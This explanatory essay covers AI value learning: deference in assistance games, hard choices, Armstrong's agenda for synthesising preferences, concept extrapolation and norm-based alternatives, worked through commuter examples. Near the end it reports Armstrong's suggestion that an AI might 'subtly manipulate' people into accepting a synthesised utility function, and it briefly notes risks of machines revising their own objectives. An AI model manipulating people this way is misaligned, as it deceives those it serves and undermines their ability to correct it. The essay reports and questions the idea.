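The bottom-left result holds because the average of the better of two values is never lower than the better of the two averages. For the bottom-right case, suppose the commuter's choices follow the softmax formula with σ = 1, instead of the normally distributed noise that the proof assumes. The roads differ by 1 point at both weights, so the commuter picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27% of the time. Asking then gives an expected reward of 5.5 − 0.27 = 5.23, still better than the 5.0 from acting without asking. But if the car is 90% sure that the weight is 0.6, taking the motorway gives 5.48 and asking gives only 5.31. A mistake by either the car or the commuter lowers the reward by 1 point, so the car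 should ask only if it is more likely to be wrong than the commuter is.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon also simulated 1,000 cases in which a machine learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while machines that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

Asking also takes the person's time. When the car thinks both weights are equally likely and the commuter is noisy, asking gains 0.23 points, so the car should not ask if the penalty for the lost time is larger than that. If there is any penalty at all, a machine that is certain of the person's utility function never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep supervising a machine should not penalise it for asking. They acknowledge that the guarantees no longer hold when the person and the machine have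 different beliefs. For example, a commuter might reject the motorway because they wrongly think it is jammed.

With several utility functions, each action has one payoff per function, and the machine ranks one action above another only if it is better under every function. If one road is better in this sense, the results in the table still hold. If the functions disagree, as they do about the motorway and the lane, the result is much weaker, because neither deferring nor choosing a road without asking is a mistake.

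In the game, the person also keeps the existing option unless the plan is better under every function. A commuter who already takes the lane will reject the motorway, and one who already takes the motorway will reject the lane, so their answer shows which road they started on, not which is better. Asking helps when the person knows something the machine doesn't, but a person with imprecise values may have nothing more to tell it.

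### Should a person settle hard choices?

In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices, in which the options are on a par, and to involve a person when one arises. She accepts that a machine may toss a coin when it is uncertain, when options can't be compared at all, or when a vague concept leaves the answer open. But she thinks the fact that options are on a par never makes a coin toss permissible.

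Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a 2025 talk in which Chang said that people facing a hard choice can either drift into an option or commit to it. In Chang's view, committing to a feature of an option makes that option more valuable for the person than it was before, which a coin flip can't do. A machine may predict the commitment but can't make it for the person. A commuter who committed to calmer mornings might afterwards accept only weights from 0.4 to 0.45, at which the lane is better than even the improved motorway. Asking the commuter would then have changed their values, whereas in the assistance game asking only reveals them.

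Chang's team has begun to build such systems. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project using simplified models, with recruitment as one example. When two candidates present a hard choice, the system flags it, and the hiring committee decides which values matter most. The committee's answer also shapes how the system handles later cases.

Wang agrees that people can resolve hard choices by deliberating, but argues that machines can't. Wang defines resolving a hard choice as forming a preference where the agent had none, through deliberation that changes the agent's own priorities. A machine can pick an option at random or apply fixed weights, but neither meets this definition. Some systems can modify their own reward functions, but Wang thinks they do so only within learning procedures that people designed for human purposes. Wang presents this as an expert judgement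 about current technology, not a proof.

It is unclear whether machines should be able to resolve hard choices by revising their own objectives. Wang warns that a machine with this ability might revise its objectives in harmful ways and become harder to understand, and that some trade-offs may be for people to make even if machines could make them. However, if we ever want to hold machines accountable for hard choices, picking at random would be a poor way to make them, because nothing in the machine's reasoning would explain the result.

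Wang also rejects Chang's view that coin tosses are never appropriate. Someone who can't choose between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday may reasonably toss a coin, even if Sartre's student shouldn't. The commuter's choice of road seems more like the holiday choice, and a car that asked its owner to decide every morning would be more annoying than respectful.

Some machines may not have time to wait for a person, which is a more serious objection to Chang's proposal that a machine should "halt its processing and await human input", as Wang quotes it. A self-driving car may face many hard choices on one journey, and handing each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could cause accidents. Wang thinks the same is probably true of automated trading, healthcare and military systems, and suggests concentrating on machines that make choices less often and have more time to make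 them.

People can sometimes avoid the delay by settling the trade-off in advance. Wang describes work by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues on how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers more widely gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but lengthens transport and adds medical risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules on historical US data, including one that ranks patients by urgency minus a penalty for distance. They discarded any rule that another rule matched or beat on every measure, such as total deaths and differences between regions, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. The chosen rule fixes the exact trade-offs, so it can allocate each liver immediately.

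## Should conflicting and unobserved values be merged into one utility function?

Policymakers can settle the trade-offs in advance for one kind of decision, such as who receives a donated liver. Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda aims to do the same for everything a person values, including conflicting values and values the person has never acted on, by combining them into one utility function. This function serves as a reward function, but it can also depend on the history of the world and the person's character, because people care about things like not speaking ill of the dead and being an honourable friend.

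The agenda responds to the theorem that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a person's values from their mistakes. Armstrong adds the normative assumption that values are found in the mental models people use when they judge one situation better than another.

### Preferences inside mental models

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong describes what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference compares situations that differ in one respect, inside a small model that leaves out nearly everything else in the world. For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema may picture the film, themselves and a friend who either comes along or doesn't, and judge that the evening would be better with the friend. Each partial preference also has a weight, which is how strongly the person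 feels about it.

People can lie about what they want and act against it, but Armstrong argues that those who knowingly lie still have a mental model in which what they really prefer is better. These models are part of how the brain reaches decisions, so a theorem about behaviour doesn't rule out learning from them. Armstrong accepts that counting these models as the person's values is a choice.

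The choice affects how the method treats temptation. A gym member may picture exercising as better when at home, but going home as better when at the gym. Both judgements are partial preferences, so the conflict alone doesn't make either one a mistake. The method treats preferences based on false beliefs differently. If someone wants to date a person only because they expect to become happy and respected, the method keeps the wishes for happiness and respect, but would steer them away from the date if the expectation were wrong.

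To find partial preferences, researchers would have to work out what patterns of brain activity represent. Armstrong thinks they could test each interpretation by checking what it predicts. If a pattern supposedly represents a rabbit, it should help predict that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to talk about rabbits. He considers finding these models the most important part of the project, but he leaves most of it to future neuroscience.

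### Asking about choices nobody has faced

A person uses only a few mental models at a time. Armstrong fills the gaps with "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that bring out a judgement without taking the person far from their ordinary state of mind. A commuter who never drives past a school could say whether it would be better if fewer cars did. The answer might reveal a concern that no choice between the motorway and the lane could.

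In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes answers that rest on a single mental model from composite answers, which combine several judgements. Even a short question can need a composite answer. For example, deciding whether ten firefighters should have gone into the burning cathedral of Notre-Dame to save a relic, given a 10% chance that all of them would die, might involve separate judgements about the relic, the risk and the firefighters' duty.

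### Adding the preferences together

The agenda then combines the partial preferences in four steps:

1. **Generalise.** Group similar partial preferences and extend each group to all situations. Judgements about one film and one friend become a general preference about films and company.
2. **Normalise.** Put the generalised preferences on a common scale. Armstrong's current method gives the best possible outcome 1 and the average outcome 0.
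3. **Add.** Multiply each preference by its weight and add up the results.
4. **Adjust.** Use the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, to raise or lower the weights.

Suppose the commuter prefers fast roads with a weight of 3, quiet roads with a weight of 2 and roads away from schools with a weight of 1. The last preference is known only from a hypothetical question. The council is planning a new road that scores 10 for speed and 6 for quiet. But it passes a school, so it scores only 4 for keeping traffic away from schools, where the motorway and the lane both score 10. The three roads' average speed score is 7 and the best is 10, so the motorway's normalised speed score is (8 − 7)/(10 − 7), or about 0.33. The other scores follow in the same way:

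| Road | Speed | Quiet | Away from schools | Total with weights 3, 2, 1 | Total with weights 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.33 | −1.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.33 |
| Lane | −1.33 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.33 |
| New road | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

The new road ranks first. But suppose the commuter would also like to care less about time and more about other people's children. If these meta-preferences change the weights to 2, 2 and 2, the lane ranks first and the new road last.

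Higher-level preferences don't automatically override lower-level ones. For example, a vague wish to live by some formal standard needn't outweigh a strong love for a particular person. Armstrong also lets each meta-preference refer only to preferences at lower levels, which avoids loops such as a simple rule that all simple rules should count for less.

Armstrong treats preferences about what kind of person to be differently from other preferences because he thinks they are more fragile. In a plain sum, a large gain in one could make up for the complete loss of another. He suggests combining them with a smoothed minimum, which depends mostly on whichever preference is least satisfied.

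The choice of scale can affect the result as much as the weights. If we leave the new road out of the calculation and keep the weights of 3 and 2, the motorway beats the lane by 2 points instead of tying with it. Armstrong wants to compare all possible worlds, so the list wouldn't change from day to day, but someone would still have to decide how to average over them. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had found no normalisation with all the formal properties he wanted, though several seemed acceptable.

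### Why a simple sum fails

In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, Armstrong later identified a more basic flaw in this way of adding preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to both B and C, and prefers B to C, D and E, all with a weight of 1. For each comparison, the simple method adds half a point to the preferred option and subtracts half a point from the other. A wins twice, so it gets 1 point. B wins three times and loses once, so it also gets 1 point, although the person directly prefers A to B. If they also preferred B to a sixth option, B would score higher than A.

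His new method treats each weight as the gap that should separate the two options. For comparisons between pairs of options, it chooses the utility function U that minimises

Σ w × [w − (U(better option) − U(worse option))]², summed over the partial preferences

If we set B's utility to 0, A gets 2/3, C gets −2/3, and D and E get −1. A is now above B. The gap between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the 1 point that the direct comparison implies and the 2 points that the two steps through B imply.

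The method always returns an answer, even when the person's judgements don't supply one. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* describes someone who thinks that Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. If they are all equally strong, the formula makes every city equally good, which contradicts all of the person's judgements.

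Missing comparisons cause a different problem. If a person has told us only that they prefer A to C and B to D, nothing connects the two pairs, so Armstrong's method gives each pair the same average utility. A and B tie at 0.5, C and D tie at −0.5, and E, which the person never mentioned, gets 0. This ranks A above D and E above C, but both rankings come from the method's convention. When Armstrong tried the method on an imaginary robot that sorted objects from a conveyor belt, the convention gave the robot positive utility for leaving some objects on the belt, which he called "very odd".

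More questions could supply the missing comparisons if the person hasn't yet considered how the options compare. But if the person finds the options incommensurable, merging their values into one utility function adds a ranking that further questions won't confirm.

### Why one utility function?

Armstrong agrees that human preferences are very far from a utility function. He wants to construct one mainly because he expects it to be stable. Without one, he argues, people's final choices depend on the order in which they meet their options. Someone might swap a chocolate mousse for a cherry pie, and the cherry pie for a maple pie, then stop when they notice that the next swap would take them back to the mousse. Their dessert would then depend on which one they were offered first.

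He also thinks that pressure to avoid losses makes people more consistent, and that some investment bankers have already trained themselves to maximise expected money within a certain range. If people become able to modify their own minds, he expects this pressure to push all their preferences towards a utility function. He would rather construct that function deliberately, while it can still include most of what people care about, than leave it to form under this pressure. He also gives a reason familiar from IRL, which is that a utility function is easier to transfer to a new agent or situation than most other ways of describing goals.

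A machine with incomplete preferences can avoid a sure loss by comparing whole plans, which weakens the argument about losses. Armstrong also points out that a utility function can represent almost any behaviour, including choices that depend on the order of the options. So having a utility function doesn't by itself prevent the drift he is worried about. To prevent it, he needs a function that doesn't change with the order of the options, and such a function also removes the freedom that imprecise values leave.

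He once devised an alternative, a class of utility functions for an agent whose preferences depended on the order of its choices. But he told the Future of Life Institute that he would "never seriously suggest building" it, and that the alternatives he knew of were ad hoc, underdefined or incomplete.

### Is an adequate function good enough?

Armstrong's procedure for constructing a person's utility function involves many arbitrary decisions, and he doesn't claim that it finds the true one. He wants a result that stays acceptable if those decisions change a little. His example is someone who cares equally about total and average happiness. A powerful AI that weighted them 45–55 might create a very different world from one that weighted them equally, but he thinks the person should find it about as good.

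Small errors in the weights do little harm in the commuter example. With weights of 3 for speed and 2 for quiet, the new road beats the others by 6 − 3s points, where s is the weight on keeping traffic away from schools. If s is really 2.1 and the machine uses 1.9, it picks the wrong road but loses only 0.3 points. Leaving out a concern can be much worse. If s is really 4 and the machine leaves schools out, it loses 6 points.

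Armstrong relies on strong general preferences to prevent disasters. Even if the program combines someone's views on pain and independence badly, their wish for everyone to stay alive will still be in the sum. He also argues that a highly intelligent AI would see that people don't want it to prevent pain by ending all human contact. A reader objected that if a separate procedure produced the AI's utility function, we can't infer from the AI's intelligence that the function is right. Armstrong replied that the AI would be approximating an ideal version of the procedure, so the argument depends on that ideal capturing what people care about. He put the chance of reaching safe AI by this route at about 10%, and the chance that some of the ideas would help other approaches at 95%.

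### Can the preferences be generalised?

Armstrong expected standard machine learning to extend partial preferences to all situations. Wei Dai objected that some extensions would require solving hard philosophical problems. For example, Dai values positive conscious experiences but has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having any. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't yet do this, and said that the problem belonged to the earlier step of working out what people's concepts refer to. Moving the problem there makes that step harder, and the rest of the procedure can't succeed without it.

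Charlie Steiner raised a related problem in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* and the discussion below it. At present, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to keep their organs in their present state may make the same choices. With better technology, the first might happily become a cyborg, while the second would refuse. An observer can't tell from their choices today which way to extend the preference.

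A commenter suggested that the program could look for cases where plausible extensions disagree and ask the person about them, much as an observer could design new roads to narrow down the commuter's w. Steiner doubted the answers would be reliable, because people often give careless and contradictory answers about remote situations.

Armstrong's fallback is to avoid futures in which familiar concepts no longer apply. He imagines a race of people bred to want to be slaves who don't enjoy being slaves. Most objections to slavery assume that it is involuntary, and people usually enjoy getting what they want. When these assumptions fail, he thinks, people have no existing preference to discover, and a terrible outcome is more likely than a wonderful one. He would therefore reduce the weight of preferences about such situations and give ambiguous situations a small penalty. This is cautious,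 but it means that the value placed on unfamiliar situations is set by the procedure rather than by the person.

### Do the questions create the answers?

Armstrong warns in the agenda that asking someone a question can create a partial preference where none existed. He intends one-step hypotheticals to limit this, and he also proposes ways to remove a machine's incentive to steer the answers. But even a short question from a neutral questioner can make someone form a view on the spot.

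In *Preference synthesis illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) ranks the Star Wars films as an example. He found that he had no complete ranking in mind until he made one, and that he would have made a substantially different one in another mood. Because he knew he would publish the list, he also leaned towards reasons he could defend. For instance, he liked *The Rise of Skywalker* a great deal but didn't feel he could justify placing it above *A New Hope*.

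He ranked those two films as equal partly because he couldn't compare them well. If a slightly better cut of one film still wouldn't have let him say which was better, they weren't equally good, and the ranking recorded a tie he didn't believe in.

Armstrong sees the exercise as evidence that people construct preference orderings and that the process has no single correct result. He expects an AI to construct them more systematically and get more stable results. But stable results wouldn't show that the person had those preferences before being asked.

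He was less sure that his meta-preferences, such as wanting to avoid cycles, were really different from ordinary preferences. In a comment on the post, Gordon Seidoh Worley doubted that people have meta-preferences that behave systematically, since wanting to be more generous, for example, might be only a loose pattern among many momentary preferences. Steiner worries, more practically, that people often endorse principles of reasoning that would be disastrous if a machine applied them, so each extra level of meta-preferences would make him trust the result less.

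### Is there anything to check the result against?

Steiner also argued that people are collections of atoms and have preferences only according to some model of them. Once we have chosen a model and a procedure for learning values, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the answer against. He found this liberating, because the task becomes modelling people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong largely agreed, and said this was why he wrote about synthesising a utility function instead of learning one.

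Steiner also thinks that Armstrong's agenda contains too many hand-designed parts and that a large model might do better without them. In image recognition, large models with a lot of computing power overtook systems built from hand-designed features, a pattern AI researchers call "the bitter lesson", after an essay by Rich Sutton. The lack of an answer to check against affects this criticism too.

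Armstrong replied to the Future of Life Institute that the lesson applies when researchers can measure success, as in a game. He argued that no data set shows how far a program should simplify someone's values, so a person has to decide. The reply is fair, but the same lack of data would prevent anyone from showing that a large model combines someone's values badly or that Armstrong's own method combines them well.

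The person could inspect the finished utility function, but Armstrong expects nearly everyone to reject it because people dislike being told what they really want, especially by a machine. This dislike is itself a preference that no finished function can satisfy. He suggests involving the person in building the function, and adds that if it seems safe enough, the AI might "subtly manipulate" the person into accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the machine less, and asked why they shouldn't be allowed to change the function. If they could, the machine would have to treat the function as provisional, and Armstrong would lose some of the stability that was his main reason for wanting one.

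He also doesn't want people to keep refining their values until they are perfectly consistent. In a story he wrote, a version of himself repeatedly becomes more compassionate. He comes to value insects as much as people, then rocks as much as people, and finally removes humanity to protect the rocks. Each version approves of the next, but the last has lost almost everything the first cared about.

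### From synthesis to concept extrapolation

Armstrong later moved to Aligned AI, where he worked on what happens when the concepts behind a goal stop fitting the world. He describes this work in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In one test, a program learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It is then shown pictures in which the face and the word don't match. The training data fit a goal about faces and a goal about text equally well, so the program generates several candidate reward functions instead of one.

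The new pictures also show which candidates are worth considering. Suppose a program has seen only pairs of zeros and pairs of ones, with one digit above the other. It could classify them by the top digit, the bottom digit or any small curve in either. If it then sees many pictures of a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the top and bottom digits. If instead the left and right halves of the digits vary separately, the useful distinction is between those halves.

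Armstrong told AXRP that there is no "true essence of human value", and that experiments will have to show how well concepts can be extended. He thinks extending them has sometimes gone well, as when the principle that "all men are created equal" became an argument for women's right to vote. His later method therefore keeps a set of reward functions when the evidence can't narrow them further. This is a feasible set, which contains guesses about a goal, rather than a permissible set, which contains acceptable goals.

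### Keeping the set

Instead of merging values, one could keep every acceptable weighting and choose actions with a decision rule that uses the whole set. Armstrong himself allowed, in a discussion of his agenda, that partial preferences may not need to be made complete before they are combined.

Merging can lose information about the commuter's values, as the new road shows. Suppose the commuter's weights on speed and quiet are still 3 and 2, but they accept any weight from 1 to 3 on keeping traffic away from schools. At a weight of 1, the new road scores 3 points higher than the others, and at a weight of 3 it scores 3 points lower. Merging these weights into their midpoint, 2, gives all three roads a total of 0, a tie that the commuter doesn't accept.

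A set preserves this information, but someone has to decide which weightings belong in it, and that raises many of the same problems as Armstrong's synthesis. Hypothetical questions can create the limits of a range just as they can create a single weight. Keeping the set also leaves open whether the council should build the road. The council can still choose, but it should not treat its choice as a discovery about what the commuter wanted.

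### Norms in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI should aim at anyone's preferences at all. They criticise approaches that treat preferences as basic, including the assumptions that people roughly maximise a utility function and that rational agents should do so. They argue that utility functions leave out incommensurable values. They want AI systems to instead follow norms that suit their social roles and are negotiated by the people affected.

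A tutor's job, for example, is to help a student learn, even if the student would prefer to be given the answers. We don't need the student's complete utility function to see that a tutoring program should sometimes refuse to give them. Norms can also cover concerns that a person's behaviour never reveals. A town could require self-driving cars to avoid school streets in the morning, whatever their owners think about school traffic.

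Wang replies that norms can conflict too. A medical assistant might have to be both honest and reassuring, and there may be no exact rate for trading one against the other. Negotiation could settle some of these conflicts in advance, but others would appear only in particular cases. Norms therefore reduce the number of values a machine has to weigh, but they don't remove the problem of incommensurable ones. They also don't help the commuter choose between the motorway and the lane, since both are acceptable ways to get to work.

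### A hierarchy of values

De Font-Reaulx proposes deriving many of a person's values from their basic values and their beliefs. This could fill some gaps without hypothetical questions, and it would avoid some mistakes in a weighted sum. If the commuter dislikes traffic near schools only because it endangers children, a sum that treated the traffic and the danger as separate preferences would count the same concern twice. And if the council built a footbridge that made the new road safe to cross, a fixed weight on school traffic would still penalise the road, whereas a value derived from safety would adjust.

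But a hierarchy doesn't show how to trade off the values at the top. The commuter may care about other people's children and about getting home to their own, and deriving the other values from these two won't show how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The hierarchy reduces the number of gaps in what we observe, but any incompleteness in the basic values remains.

### Learning without a correct answer

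Some researchers look for good ways to choose among values without assuming that a correct set exists. Their proposals differ in what they use in place of a correct set.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers someone whose values change over time. He proposes combining the beliefs and utilities of their past, present and future selves, giving more weight to selves they are more closely connected to. Suppose a commuter is choosing a long-term road pass. Their past self had a w of 0.9, their present self has 0.7, and they expect their future self to have 0.3. The motorway beats the lane by 4 points for the past self and 2 for the present self, but loses by 2 for the future self. With equal weights, the motorway wins by 1.33 points on average. With weights of 10% for the past, 30% for the present and 60% for the future, the lane wins by 0.2. Pettigrew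 gives no fixed formula for choosing these weights, but he offers considerations such as how much a past self sacrificed and how many beliefs and hopes a future self will share. His method still merges everything into one function, though he presents the merger as a decision.

Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms's *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020) looks at how people compare what is at stake for each of them. Suppose two colleagues share a car and prefer different roads. She thinks the choice matters twice as much to her as to him, and he thinks it matters equally to both. Each gives way a little until they agree on a ratio, say 1.5, and they take her road. The ratio is a convention, and they could have settled on another. This may accurately describe how people get along, but the procedure doesn't ensure that the convention is fair to someone who wasn't part of the agreement.

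Abram Demski's proposal lets the standards improve. People start with several rough specifications of a safe question-answering system. Systems drawn from these evaluate one another and propose better specifications, and the process repeats until a further round changes nothing. To limit the damage from a faulty standard, each round selects at random from the systems that score well instead of taking the top one. People can always add another round, so no standard is final. The proposal is only a sketch, and it depends on the first specifications being good enough for later ones to improve on.

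### Written principles

AI companies have meanwhile come to rely on the simpler method of writing down the values they want. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, both revised in 2026, describe in prose how a model should behave and what it should care about. They set some firm limits and priorities and leave much of the remaining weighing to the model's judgement, rather than reducing these values to a weighted sum.

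These documents state some of what researchers once hoped to infer from behaviour, such as that a model should be honest. They can also include concerns that people's choices never reveal. But they describe how a model should treat people in general. A model instructed to respect a commuter's priorities still has to learn what those priorities are, and whether they include an exact rate for trading speed against quiet.
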